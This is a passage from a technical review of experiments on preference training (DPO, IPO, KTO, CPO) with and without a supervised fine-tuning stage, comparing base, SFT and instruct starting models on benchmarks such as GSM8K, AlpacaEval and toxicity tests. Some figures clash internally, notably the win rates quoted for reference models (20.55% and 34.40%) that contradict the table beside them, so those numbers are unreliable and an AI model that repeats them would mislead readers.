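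The result for small budgets may partly reflect the training settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was ten times lower for DPO than for SFT. Both stages ran for two epochs with 16 examples per update, so 100 preference pairs produced only about 12 updates and 1,000 pairs produced 125. So few small updates are unlikely to change a model much. A higher learning rate might have changed the budget at which preference data began to help, but the study used only one rate for each stage.

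### The cold start

Raghavendra and colleagues call DPO's poor results on raw base models the cold-start problem, and found it was worse for smaller models. Supervised fine-tuning alone improved Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on every task as the data grew. With DPO alone, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The larger ones eventually improved at instruction following and summarisation, but only modestly at maths. An older study, *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), found that DPO degraded a relatively weak base model, LLaMA-1.

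Raghavendra and colleagues tested how little SFT would be enough for Llama-3.1-8B. With a budget of 10,000 examples, they cut the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 100 and then to none. Giving SFT less than 10% of the budget improved results on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as demonstrations were added.

They then checked 50 of the maths answers by hand for a correct final answer, any reasoning in several steps, and the layout given in the instructions. The instructions asked for numbered steps, followed by the final number on its own line. The base model often ignored them and answered with a word or phrase. Training on 10,000 preference pairs encouraged some reasoning in steps, but didn't teach the exact layout or meaningfully improve the results.

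In one of the printed examples, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the correct answer for the boots is $104. The table gives each model's answer and the average length of its 50 maths answers.

| Training given to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Average length (characters) | Answer to the boots problem |
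|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 | $94, in the right layout, after subtracting $5 instead of adding it |
| 10,000 preference pairs | 568 | None; it repeats one meaningless line |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 preference pairs | 446 | $104, in the right layout |

The training answers averaged 457 characters. DPO on the base model produced answers about a quarter longer, and Raghavendra and colleagues describe many of the model's answers as rambling. When the model was fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations before DPO, its answers were close to the training length.

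The maths experiment varies both whether the model has had SFT and how closely the preference pairs resemble its own answers. The answers in the pairs came from a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already trained on 1,000 maths demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues chose that model because it had some mathematical ability, and used the same pairs for every model in the study. The pairs were therefore off-policy for the raw base model, whereas the model with a 10% SFT share had almost the same training as the model that produced them. Some of the 15 to 20% gain may come from this closer match.

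### What the examples cost

Comparing datasets by number of examples ignores any difference in price between a demonstration and a preference pair. For the synthetic maths data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each demonstration GPT-4o wrote and $0.0011 for each preference pair it judged, so $10 buys about 4,300 demonstrations or 9,100 preference pairs. For human work, they cite published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference pair, which are roughly similar.

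They replotted their results for Llama-3.1-8B at several price ratios, with a demonstration costing from ten times to one-fifth as much as a preference pair. Spending a large share of the budget on SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a preference pair. Otherwise it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the money on preference data.

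These prices leave out the cost of the 1,000 demonstrations used to fine-tune the model that wrote the answers in the maths pairs. The demonstrations would add only about $2.30 at GPT-4o prices, but $500 or more if people wrote them. Even the runs with an SFT share of 0% therefore relied indirectly on supervised data.

Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 maths examples took about an hour on an L40S GPU rented at $1.75 an hour, or roughly $0.0002 per example, although the paper gives $0.00001. The correct figure is about a fifth of the price of a GPT-4o preference judgement and far below the price of a human label.

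### A classification task where DPO alone was enough

The clearest exception comes from a small model. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to detect whether two Quora questions have the same meaning. They turned about 283,000 labelled question pairs into preference data by marking the correct label as chosen and the incorrect one as rejected.

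| Training given to GPT-2 | Best accuracy on the development set |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Feng and Yang found that DPO without SFT performed about as well as the alternatives. They ran each version once and don't treat the small differences between versions as statistically significant. They suggest the results were similar because the preference pairs carry nearly the same information as the supervised labels.

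The algebra makes their point stronger. The DPO formula printed in the paper leaves out the reference model. Let p be the probability of the correct label. There are only two labels, so the incorrect one has a probability of 1 − p and the printed loss is:

−ln σ( β × ln[p/(1 − p)] )

With a beta of 1, σ(ln[p/(1 − p)]) equals p, so the loss becomes −ln p, which is the supervised loss. Feng and Yang used a beta of 0.2, which changes how much weight each example gets, but training still only raises the probability of the correct label. Restoring the reference model would add a fixed offset for each example. "DPO only" was therefore close to supervised training.

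GPT-2 didn't need to learn an answer format either, because Feng and Yang attached a small output layer that chooses between the two labels. The model therefore could not add unnecessary text, omit its answer or print stray markers.

Their other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines, which does require free text. DPO always followed SFT in those experiments, so they don't show what DPO alone would have done. The best gain over SFT was 0.28 points on a measure of textual overlap where models scored about 42. Changing only the random seed shifted the SFT model's score by a similar amount. DPO had only 65 to 325 preference pairs to learn from.

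### SFT and non-SFT starts in the COALA experiments

In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) compared DPO with their own method, COALA, which leaves the language model frozen and trains a small network on top of it to steer word choice. Their experiments covered six models, from 82 million to 8 billion parameters, and included runs that started with SFT and runs that started without it.

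Feng and Pilanci report that DPO alone often did no better than a large SFT model, and that it needed an SFT start to be effective. ORPO seemed to depend less on SFT, although *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* finds that ORPO also improves with a separate supervised stage. Feng and Pilanci publish no benchmark scores that compare DPO with and without an SFT start. Their scores for preference-trained models come from SFT starts, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

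The experiments also use "without SFT" loosely, to mean starting from an off-the-shelf model that had not been fine-tuned on the task's data. One of the six models, Dolphin-2.6-7B, was already instruction-tuned, so it was not a base model even without this extra step.

Even when training started from an SFT model, the benefit of DPO depended on the benchmark. When Feng and Pilanci trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, DPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7.4% to 18.9%, but lowered its MT-Bench score from 5.0 to 3.9. For Mistral-7B, the win rate rose from 6.2% to 17.7% and the MT-Bench score fell from 3.6 to 1.9. The MT-Bench scores are averages over only twenty questions, so they are less reliable than usual.

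The project's web page, *COALA* (2026), mentions runs with and without SFT for its plots of reward margins. For DPO, these margins measure change from each model's own reference, so they cannot show whether starting with or without SFT led to better answers.

### Why DPO alone falls short

The models' failure to learn an answer format explains much of the evidence. DPO gives a model only a weak signal about anything the two answers in a pair share, whereas SFT trains it to reproduce the whole answer, including the parts that every good answer shares. In a typical pair, both answers end properly and keep to the assistant's turn, and the Zephyr model trained with DPO alone had trouble doing either. The maths pairs came from a model that had already learned the numbered layout, so both answers in many pairs probably used it.

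The GPT-2 result is also consistent with this, because the output layer supplied the format. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) provides further evidence from models that handle images as well as text. It uses DPO as the first training stage on a base model, but adds the SFT loss on the chosen answers to the DPO loss, which restores the supervised signal without a separate SFT stage.

Format may not explain the whole gap, and the maths experiment doesn't show how much of it format does explain. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the models without worked examples in the prompt. A base model can often pick up the right format from a few examples, so by including some they could have measured how much of the gap came from format and how much from reasoning.

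Raghavendra and colleagues' explanation involves both answer format and the reference model. Step-by-step answers are rare under the base model, and DPO penalises large departures from its reference. After a little SFT, those answers are no longer rare, and the SFT model is a more compatible reference. Lowering beta for DPO on the base model improved their maths results only slightly, with both 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. If the penalty were the main obstacle, lowering beta should have helped much more, as it did for very rare styles in the idealised calculation.

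The effect may have been small because the reference model influences training only by weakening the updates as the margin grows. If the updates are small, training may end before the reference model has much effect, whereas the calculation assumed that training continues to the optimum.

These experiments all used the starting model as the DPO reference, so they don't separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the reference. A run that started from the base model but used an SFT model as the reference would help show which one matters.

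Too little data is a weaker explanation. The DPO-only Zephyr model trained on 64,000 prompts and still couldn't end its turn. In the maths experiment, replacing 1,000 of the 10,000 preference pairs with demonstrations improved the result without adding data. More data did help the larger Llama models with instruction following and summarisation, so quantity probably matters more once a base model can produce roughly the right kind of answer.

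Mismatched preference pairs may still be part of the problem, since both UltraFeedback and the maths pairs contain answers that the base model did not write. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-7B with repeated rounds of DPO on a total of 8,000 preference pairs. The model reached an average score of 47.8 on maths benchmarks, compared with 45.7 for a model trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. Repeated rounds usually allow developers to collect new answers from the current model, which keeps the pairs close to what it would write. The method avoids large-scale SFT data, though it may still include a small supervised component. The result shows that starting DPO without a large supervised stage doesn't always lead to weak maths results.

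Reinforcement learning also has a cold-start problem, but for a different reason. It needs some of the model's own attempts to succeed and others to fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends SFT first when a model can't yet produce attempts that a grader could score, and suggests that a few hundred to a few thousand good examples are often enough. Ordinary DPO can run without any attempts from the model, so a developer may not notice a cold-start problem until training is over.

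### Small models and LoRA

Raghavendra and colleagues used LoRA for all of their main experiments and only tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because thousands of runs on a 70-billion-parameter model would have cost too much. LoRA probably did not cause the cold start, since the Zephyr experiments updated every weight and had the same problem. LoRA could still affect the best split between SFT and preference data.

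With full fine-tuning of GPT-2, DPO raised accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05%. With LoRA, it raised accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%, a gain about four times as large from a lower starting point. LoRA may have left the supervised model with more room for improvement, in which case an experiment with LoRA would overstate what preference training adds. These differences are small and come from one classification task, so they are weak evidence. Uneven training can also distort comparisons, as in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), where DPO used LoRA for one epoch and SFT ran for two.

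The experiments do not show whether the cold start disappears in much larger models. DPO alone worked better at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but this range is narrow and the trend was weak for maths. A figure such as "10% SFT" also does not transfer directly to a general assistant, because Raghavendra and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, with one fixed layout for maths. An assistant has to learn many formats and handle long conversations, which 1,000 demonstrations might not cover.

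There is even less evidence about safety. None of these ablations measured refusal rates, and Tunstall and colleagues state that their work did not address safety. When they asked their models to write a scam text message, both the SFT model and the model trained with SFT and then DPO wrote one, though the DPO model added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

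## Experiments that compare base and instruction-tuned starting models

Most studies that skip SFT do not include finished chat models. Researchers can compare the two starting points directly by training a base model and an instruction-tuned version of it on the same preference pairs. Two studies did this with Mistral-7B, and one of them also measured toxicity. Several other papers compare "Base" and "Instruct" setups, but they usually change the preference data along with the model.

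### Helpful and harmless data on four models

In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar and colleagues ran more than 300 experiments on four 7-billion-parameter models: the base models LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7B, and their instruction-tuned counterparts, Vicuna-v1.3 and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

They trained the models for helpfulness and for harmlessness, using two public datasets:

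- **HH-RLHF** is Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, with more than 42,000 pairs for each preference. Many of its harmless answers decline to respond at all.
- **BeaverTails** has safe answers that give more information. Each answer has a safety label, and another label marks the better answer of the two. For harmless pairs, Thakkar and colleagues chose a safe answer over an unsafe one. For helpful pairs they chose the better answer, without regard to its safety label.

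Thakkar and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the same datasets. They trained with either LoRA or QLoRA, a variant that saves memory by storing weights at lower precision, and used five random seeds. Every run lasted 700 steps of 16 examples each, or about 11,200 examples.

To measure toxicity, they gave the models the 1,000 most severe prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with a reward model for toxic text. A higher score means safer text. The table shows the scores after DPO on BeaverTails with QLoRA.

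| Preference pairs used for DPO | Mistral-7B (base) | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Harmless | −3.70 | 3.52 |
| Helpful | −9.38 | 2.17 |
| Harmless and helpful | −9.42 | −0.03 |

The two models started with about the same score. DPO on the same harmless pairs made the base model much more toxic but the Instruct model safer. Supervised fine-tuning on the harmless data improved both models, bringing the base model to 1.86 and the Instruct model to 1.98.

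This damage did not show up on knowledge tests. After DPO on the harmless pairs, the base model still scored 59.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its score on BBH, a set of 23 difficult tasks, rose from 39.5% to 40.2%.

### Whether DPO is more faithful to harmlessness

Thakkar and colleagues conclude that DPO follows the harmlessness preference more faithfully than SFT in both base and instruction-tuned models. The fall from 1.26 to −3.70 contradicts this, but most of their other results support it. The next table gives the toxicity scores after training on harmless data, with SFT first and DPO second in each cell.

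| Model | BeaverTails, QLoRA | BeaverTails, LoRA | HH-RLHF, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (base) | 2.01 / 3.36 | 1.74 / 3.20 | 1.22 / 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 1.86 / −3.70 | 1.59 / 0.64 | 0.88 / 3.20 |
| Vicuna-v1.3 | 2.25 / 4.71 | 2.01 / 5.37 | 0.03 / 4.68 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.98 / 3.52 | 1.98 / 5.12 | 0.53 / 2.66 |

DPO has the higher score in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions involve base Mistral and BeaverTails, and the damage is much smaller with LoRA than with QLoRA. These results therefore do not show that harmlessness training with DPO generally makes base models more toxic.

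Thakkar and colleagues suspect that base Mistral could not represent the reward for harmlessness, since in DPO the model being trained also serves as the reward model. But DPO on harmless data gave LLaMA-1, a weaker base model, better toxicity scores than SFT did, which is evidence against this explanation.

A model can also score well on toxicity while performing poorly on other tasks. After DPO on the harmless half of HH-RLHF, base Mistral had a good toxicity score of 3.20, but its accuracy on BBH fell from 39.5% to 14.9% and its MMLU score from 59.0% to 48.4%. It won only 0.5% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The many non-answers in HH-RLHF may have pushed the model towards text that is free of toxic language but useless.

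### DPO and SFT on AlpacaEval

The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is more regular on AlpacaEval, where the study reports win rates against GPT-4. These are the results for BeaverTails with QLoRA:

| Model | Harmless data: SFT | Harmless data: DPO | Helpful data: SFT | Helpful data: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (base) | 2.9% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 7.3% | 4.0% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
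| Vicuna-v1.3 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.0% | 8.1% | 15.3% |

Thakkar and colleagues found that SFT did better than DPO on both base models, while DPO did better on both instruction-tuned models. The LoRA runs on BeaverTails gave the same result in all eight comparisons. They therefore recommend instruction-tuning a model with SFT before applying DPO.

In the HH-RLHF runs, DPO again did better than SFT on the instruction-tuned models, but with helpful data it also did better on the base models (3.1% against 2.4% for Mistral, and 2.2% against 0.4% for LLaMA-1). The rule that base models need SFT and instruction-tuned models benefit from DPO therefore depends partly on the dataset.

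The study gives no AlpacaEval scores for the starting models before further training, so its results show which method did better from each starting model, but not whether DPO improved Mistral-7B-Instruct or SFT made it worse. Thakkar and colleagues found that further SFT often lowered the performance of instruction-tuned models on other benchmarks, so some of the gap between DPO and SFT may come from SFT making the model worse.

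The prompt format may also have put the base models at a disadvantage. Thakkar and colleagues formatted the training examples with the chat templates of Vicuna and Mistral, which were probably unfamiliar to the base models. The Zephyr model trained with DPO but without SFT also had trouble with its chat template.

### Mixing the two preferences

Training on helpful and harmless pairs together gave worse results than training on one kind. After DPO on the mixture, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a toxicity score of −0.03 (higher is better), compared with 1.27 before DPO and 3.52 after DPO on harmless pairs alone. SFT on the mixture lowered the score less, to 0.99.

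Thakkar and colleagues attribute the loss to conflicting answers for similar prompts. The way they built the pairs could produce direct contradictions. If an unsafe answer in BeaverTails was better than a safe one, it would be the chosen answer in the helpful set and the rejected answer in the harmless set.

Merging separately trained models avoided the problem for the Instruct model. Thakkar and colleagues trained one copy on helpful pairs and another on harmless pairs, then combined the weights using DARE. The merged model won 15.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons and had a toxicity score of 3.72, slightly better on each measure than the best single-preference DPO model. Merging the two DPO-trained base models did not repair the damage and left the toxicity score at −8.60.

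On one A100 GPU with 40GB of memory, SFT took about 15 minutes on BeaverTails and 20 on HH-RLHF. For the same number of steps, DPO took about 60 minutes on BeaverTails and 90 on HH-RLHF, which is four to four and a half times as long.

### Three starting points for Mistral-7B

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) added an SFT model to the comparison, using three starting models: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same model after SFT on UltraChat, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They trained all three on the same 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs with DPO and three related methods (IPO, KTO and CPO). The study appeared at an ACL student workshop in July 2025.

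Every run updated all the model's weights for one epoch with a beta of 0.1. A run typically took five to eight hours on six A100 GPUs, or 30 to 48 GPU-hours.

The table shows DPO's results on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions.

| Training | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then SFT | 60.9 | 43.7 | 26.8 |
| Base, then DPO | 63.1 | 51.2 | 36.0 |
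| Base, then SFT, then DPO | 59.9 | 44.8 | 30.6 |
| Instruct, then SFT | 61.0 | 49.5 | 37.7 |
| Instruct, then DPO | 61.6 | 68.2 | 33.6 |

DPO produced a better model on all three benchmarks when SFT was skipped. It also averaged higher over seven reasoning benchmarks when it started from the base model (70.6) than from the SFT model (68.3). These results seem to contradict the Zephyr ablation, in which DPO without SFT failed badly on the same base model and largely the same preference data.

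Much of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Saeidi and colleagues included five worked examples in each GSM8K and MMLU prompt, which showed the model what an answer should look like. They gave no examples for TruthfulQA, but scored it by the probabilities the model assigned to fixed answers, so the model did not have to write a reply or end its turn. A base model that has not learned the format of a conversation can still do well on such tests.

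MT-Bench requires the model to hold a conversation. On that benchmark, the base model trained with DPO or IPO scored lower than the SFT model, which agrees with the Zephyr result. The base model trained with KTO or CPO scored about as well as the SFT model.

The maths results also help explain a finding by Raghavendra and colleagues, who tested DPO on base models without worked examples and found it weak at maths. With examples in the prompt, Mistral after DPO alone beat Mistral after SFT by nine points on GSM8K. The two studies used different models and training data, but the contrast suggests that a good part of the earlier weakness came from a missing answer format.

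It is less clear whether DPO improved the base model. Saeidi and colleagues do not give scores for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning, so the lead of 63.1 over 60.9 on MMLU could mean that DPO raised the score or that SFT on UltraChat lowered it. The second explanation is plausible because adding DPO after SFT did not recover the lost points.

The same uncertainty affects the study's main claim about instruction-tuned models, that preference training greatly improves their truthfulness. The study compares a score of 68.2 after DPO with 49.5 after further SFT on UltraChat. If the SFT lowered the Instruct model's original score, DPO may have left that score almost unchanged.

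### How IPO, KTO and CPO compare

The starting point affected the four methods differently, most of all on GSM8K:

| Method | GSM8K: base start | GSM8K: SFT start | GSM8K: Instruct start | TruthfulQA: base start | TruthfulQA: SFT start | TruthfulQA: Instruct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.0 | 30.6 | 33.6 | 51.2 | 44.8 | 68.2 |
| IPO | 19.9 | 31.3 | 38.1 | 52.3 | 41.4 | 67.0 |
| KTO | 42.2 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 67.0 |
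| CPO | 34.2 | 27.9 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 63.9 |

IPO did well at maths only after SFT, while the other three methods did better without it. On TruthfulQA, the starting models finished in the same order under all four methods, with the Instruct model first and the SFT model last. This order probably comes from the starting models rather than the loss, because the four methods use different losses.

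For MT-Bench, Saeidi and colleagues tabulate only the runs that began with the Instruct model:

| Further training of Mistral-7B-Instruct | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.78 | 7.16 | 7.47 |
| DPO | 7.61 | 7.42 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 7.88 | 7.32 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 7.66 | 7.36 | 7.51 |
| CPO | 7.18 | 6.98 | 7.08 |

In the paper's table, IPO scores highest and KTO is level with DPO, contrary to the text's claim that KTO did best here. Apart from CPO's lower score, the differences are too small to rank the methods on such a short test.

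Saeidi and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs for the SFT model. All four methods reached their best MT-Bench scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, rather than the full 63,000. The researchers suggest that SFT had already produced most of the improvement.

### Changing the reference model

In these experiments too, the starting model was always DPO's reference. Two other studies kept the starting weights fixed and changed only the reference.

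When the two models differ, the DPO loss no longer begins at the same value for every pair. The weight on a pair's first update becomes:

σ( β × ln[q(chosen)/q(rejected)] − β × ln[p(chosen)/p(rejected)] )

As before, q is the reference model and p is the model in training. Suppose p initially assigns both answers the same probability, while q assigns the chosen answer about 55 times the probability of the rejected one, a log-ratio of 4. With a beta of 1, the weight is σ(4), or 0.98. If q instead assigns the rejected answer the higher probability by the same factor, the weight is only 0.02. With a beta of 0.01, the two weights are 0.51 and 0.49, so q has almost no influence on which pairs get the most weight at the start of training.

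Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tried three references for each of two SFT models. The first SFT model came from Mistral-7B. The second, Tülu 2, came from Llama-2-7B. They trained on UltraFeedback and report the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 across several values of beta:

| Reference model | Mistral SFT model | Tülu 2 SFT model |
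|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| The starting model itself | 16.25% | 10.46% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25% | 7.85% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37% | 11.17% |

The best reference for each model was a finished chat model from its own family. A stronger reference did not always work better. The Mistral SFT model improved more with Mistral-7B-Instruct (20.55% win rate) as its reference than with Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40%). With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the reference, Tülu 2 ended up worse than before training, and its output degenerated at low values of beta.

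Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a reference has to be similar enough to the model being trained, perhaps in its architecture or pre-training data. Two starting models are weak evidence for a general rule, and Tülu 2's gain from switching to the Llama reference was only 0.7 points.

The best beta was 1.0 when the reference was a well-matched chat model, and 0.01 or 0.02 when each SFT model was its own reference. This fits the calculation above, in which a separate reference has a large effect only if beta is high. A low beta makes more sense when the reference is the model that developers want to improve.

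Beta can also be too low. When the Mistral SFT model was its own reference, it scored 14.03% at a beta of 0.1, 16.25% at 0.01 and 12.36% at 0.005. At 0.005, Tülu 2 no longer produced usable text.

Liu, Liu and Cohan also removed the reference model from the DPO loss without adding another safeguard. The Mistral model then reached 12.84%, and its answers were about twice as long as after ordinary DPO. So the reference model helped, even though a strong penalty for deviating from it limited performance.

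### A DPO-trained model as the reference

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) produced a better reference model without an outside model. They trained a model with DPO once, then went back to the original weights and ran DPO again on the same data, using the first trained model as the reference. In the second run, this reference gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned successfully.

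They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, starting from both SFT models and released Instruct models. The second run improved the length-controlled win rate from every start:

| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with a DPO-trained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B after SFT | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% |

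Extra training does not explain the gain. When Pan, Shen and colleagues trained the two Llama models for a second epoch with ordinary DPO, the SFT model reached 11.0% and the Instruct model fell to 35.2%.

In another experiment, the researchers split UltraFeedback into halves, A and B, and trained a smaller Qwen model on each. A reference model that had trained on the same half worked better than one that had trained on the other half. On half A, they gave win rates of 13.9% and 12.9%, compared with 11.6% for the usual reference. On half B, the three win rates were within 0.3 points, so the benefit varies with the data.

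These gains are small compared with the difference between starting from an SFT model and starting from an Instruct model. The choice of reference model matters, but it is unlikely to account for most of that difference. Neither study started from a raw base model, so neither shows whether a good reference model could make up for the lack of SFT.

### Gains from SFT models and from Instruct models

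Many more results come from the "Base" and "Instruct" setups that Meng and colleagues introduced, in which "Base" means an SFT model. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) ran both setups on Llama-3-8B with two datasets, UltraFeedback and the much smaller HelpSteer2, which gave about 7,000 pairs. The table shows their DPO results alongside those of Pan, Shen and colleagues. All figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, before and after DPO.

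| Study and model | From the SFT model | Gain (points) | From the Instruct model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and Tian: Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 4.8% → 22.5% | 17.8 | 33.4% → 44.2% | 10.8 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian: Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 8.0% → 18.5% | 10.5 | 33.4% → 40.9% | 7.5 |
| Pan, Shen and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1% → 10.5% | 4.4 | 19.0% → 36.3% | 17.3 |
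| Pan, Shen and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% → 24.8% | 6.2 | 31.2% → 52.2% | 21.0 |

In every row, the Instruct model outperforms the DPO-trained SFT model both before and after its own DPO training. Developers who want the best chat model would do better to start from a released Instruct version if one is available.

The studies differ on which starting model gains more from DPO. Rashidinejad and Tian found larger gains for the SFT models, while Pan, Shen and colleagues found larger gains for the Instruct models. The results still conflict when the win rates are converted to odds. On UltraFeedback, DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 5.8 for the Llama-3-8B SFT model and by 1.6 for the Instruct model. For Llama-3.2-3B, it multiplied them by 1.8 for the SFT model and by 2.4 for the Instruct model.

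Whether the SFT or Instruct version of a model gains more from DPO can even depend on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the Qwen SFT model gained far more than the Instruct model. DPO raised the SFT model's win rate from 9.4% to 33.1% and the Instruct model's from 55.9% to 62.9%.

### Side effects on other tasks

Preference training also affected skills outside the chat benchmarks, where results differed more consistently between the two starting models. Rashidinejad and Tian trained with 15 preference methods, including DPO and their own, and tested instruction following with IFEval. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, every method raised the SFT model's score and lowered the Instruct model's.

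DPO raised the SFT model's score from 33.6 to 41.1 but lowered the Instruct model's score from 54.4 to 54.1. Other methods lowered the Instruct model's score by up to 6.8 points. Meta had already trained the Instruct model to follow instructions well, and preference training on general helpfulness weakened that ability.

The pattern was reversed in maths, where DPO on HelpSteer2 lowered the SFT model's GSM8K score from 37.1 to 32.5 but raised the Instruct model's from 75.3 to 76.4. The changes across eight benchmarks nearly cancelled out, leaving the average score 0.2 points higher for the SFT model and 0.5 points higher for the Instruct model.

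The paper reports a larger contrast with UltraFeedback. The average rose from 55.2 to 59.7 for the SFT model and fell from 62.5 to 62.1 for the Instruct model. These figures need checking, because the DPO row for the Instruct model is identical to the HelpSteer2 row for another method, SPPO. The DPO row for the SFT model also matches the SimPO row on every benchmark except GSM8K.

Rashidinejad and Tian offer a theoretical reason why a good starting model can get worse. Preference labels are noisy, because people sometimes choose the worse answer. If the best answer appears in only a few comparisons, it may lose them by chance, and DPO will then make the model less likely to produce it.

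The proof uses a problem with three possible answers and a starting model that is already the best available. For any positive beta, DPO has at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.1 points of reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The same bad luck can affect a poor starting model, but its reward has less room to fall.

### Differences that the comparisons do not control

Thakkar and colleagues suspect that the instruction-tuned models had already seen data similar to the benchmarks. If so, these models' scores reflect more than a general ability to follow instructions. Saeidi and colleagues compared the Mistral 0.1 base model with the Mistral 0.2 Instruct model, so other changes between versions could have affected their results.

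The amount of SFT before DPO affects the results, so an "SFT model" is not a fixed point of comparison either. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which studied models that look for security flaws in code, found that DPO's results kept improving as the preceding SFT ran for more epochs. Tunstall and colleagues found the opposite for Zephyr.

The source of the preference pairs is a larger problem. Meng and colleagues used off-policy pairs for the SFT models and on-policy pairs for the Instruct models, which may understate what DPO can do for an SFT model. Rashidinejad and Tian kept this design, as did Pan, Shen and colleagues. Liu, Fang and colleagues also used it in their survey and found the improvements from Instruct models "more nuanced".

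New answers also change what a model learns from the pairs. Pan, Shen and colleagues measured the difference in length between the two answers in each pair, as a share of the longer answer's length. This averaged 0.47 in the original UltraFeedback data, 0.30 for answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.22 for those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

DPO then roughly doubled the length of the SFT models' answers but lengthened the Instruct models' answers by only 4% and 12%. The SFT models started with much shorter answers, so part of what they learned was probably to write longer ones.

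Using the same pairs for both models, as Thakkar and Saeidi did, removes this difference but may create another, because a fixed set of answers can be closer to what one model would write than to what the other would. A fuller test would compare four runs, training each model once on shared pairs and once on its own pairs. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes using UltraFeedback in both setups, but still with the older Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

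Using the same beta for every starting model can also favour one of them. When Pan, Shen and colleagues tuned beta separately for each model, the best value for DPO was 0.005 for both SFT models, 0.05 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Saeidi and colleagues used 0.1 throughout. That is well above the best values for the SFT models in both reference-model studies, so DPO may have performed unusually poorly from their SFT model.

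Strong models also have less room to improve on some tests. In Rashidinejad and Tian's UltraFeedback experiments, DPO raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from 6.1 to 7.0, while the Instruct model's score stayed at 8.3. An unchanged score near the top of a benchmark may mean that DPO had no effect or that the test could not detect an improvement.

Safety tests have the same limit. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) mainly studies "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove their tendency to refuse, but it repeats the training on the original releases. After ordinary DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 0% of prompts on AdvBench, 0.7% on HEx-PHI and 6.7% on SorryBench, three collections of harmful requests. The corresponding rates for the newer Qwen3-8B were 0.2%, 0% and 5.3%.

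The paper reports that these models already refused almost every prompt in its benchmarks. On such tests, DPO can hardly raise an already-aligned model's safety score, although it could still lower it.

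## Methods meant to work without a separate supervised stage

DPO gives a base model little training in whatever the chosen and rejected answers have in common, such as the format of a reply. ORPO and CPO deal with this by adding an SFT loss to the preference loss. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. Another approach keeps the DPO loss but uses answers written by the base model and scored by a checker or reward model.

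### ORPO

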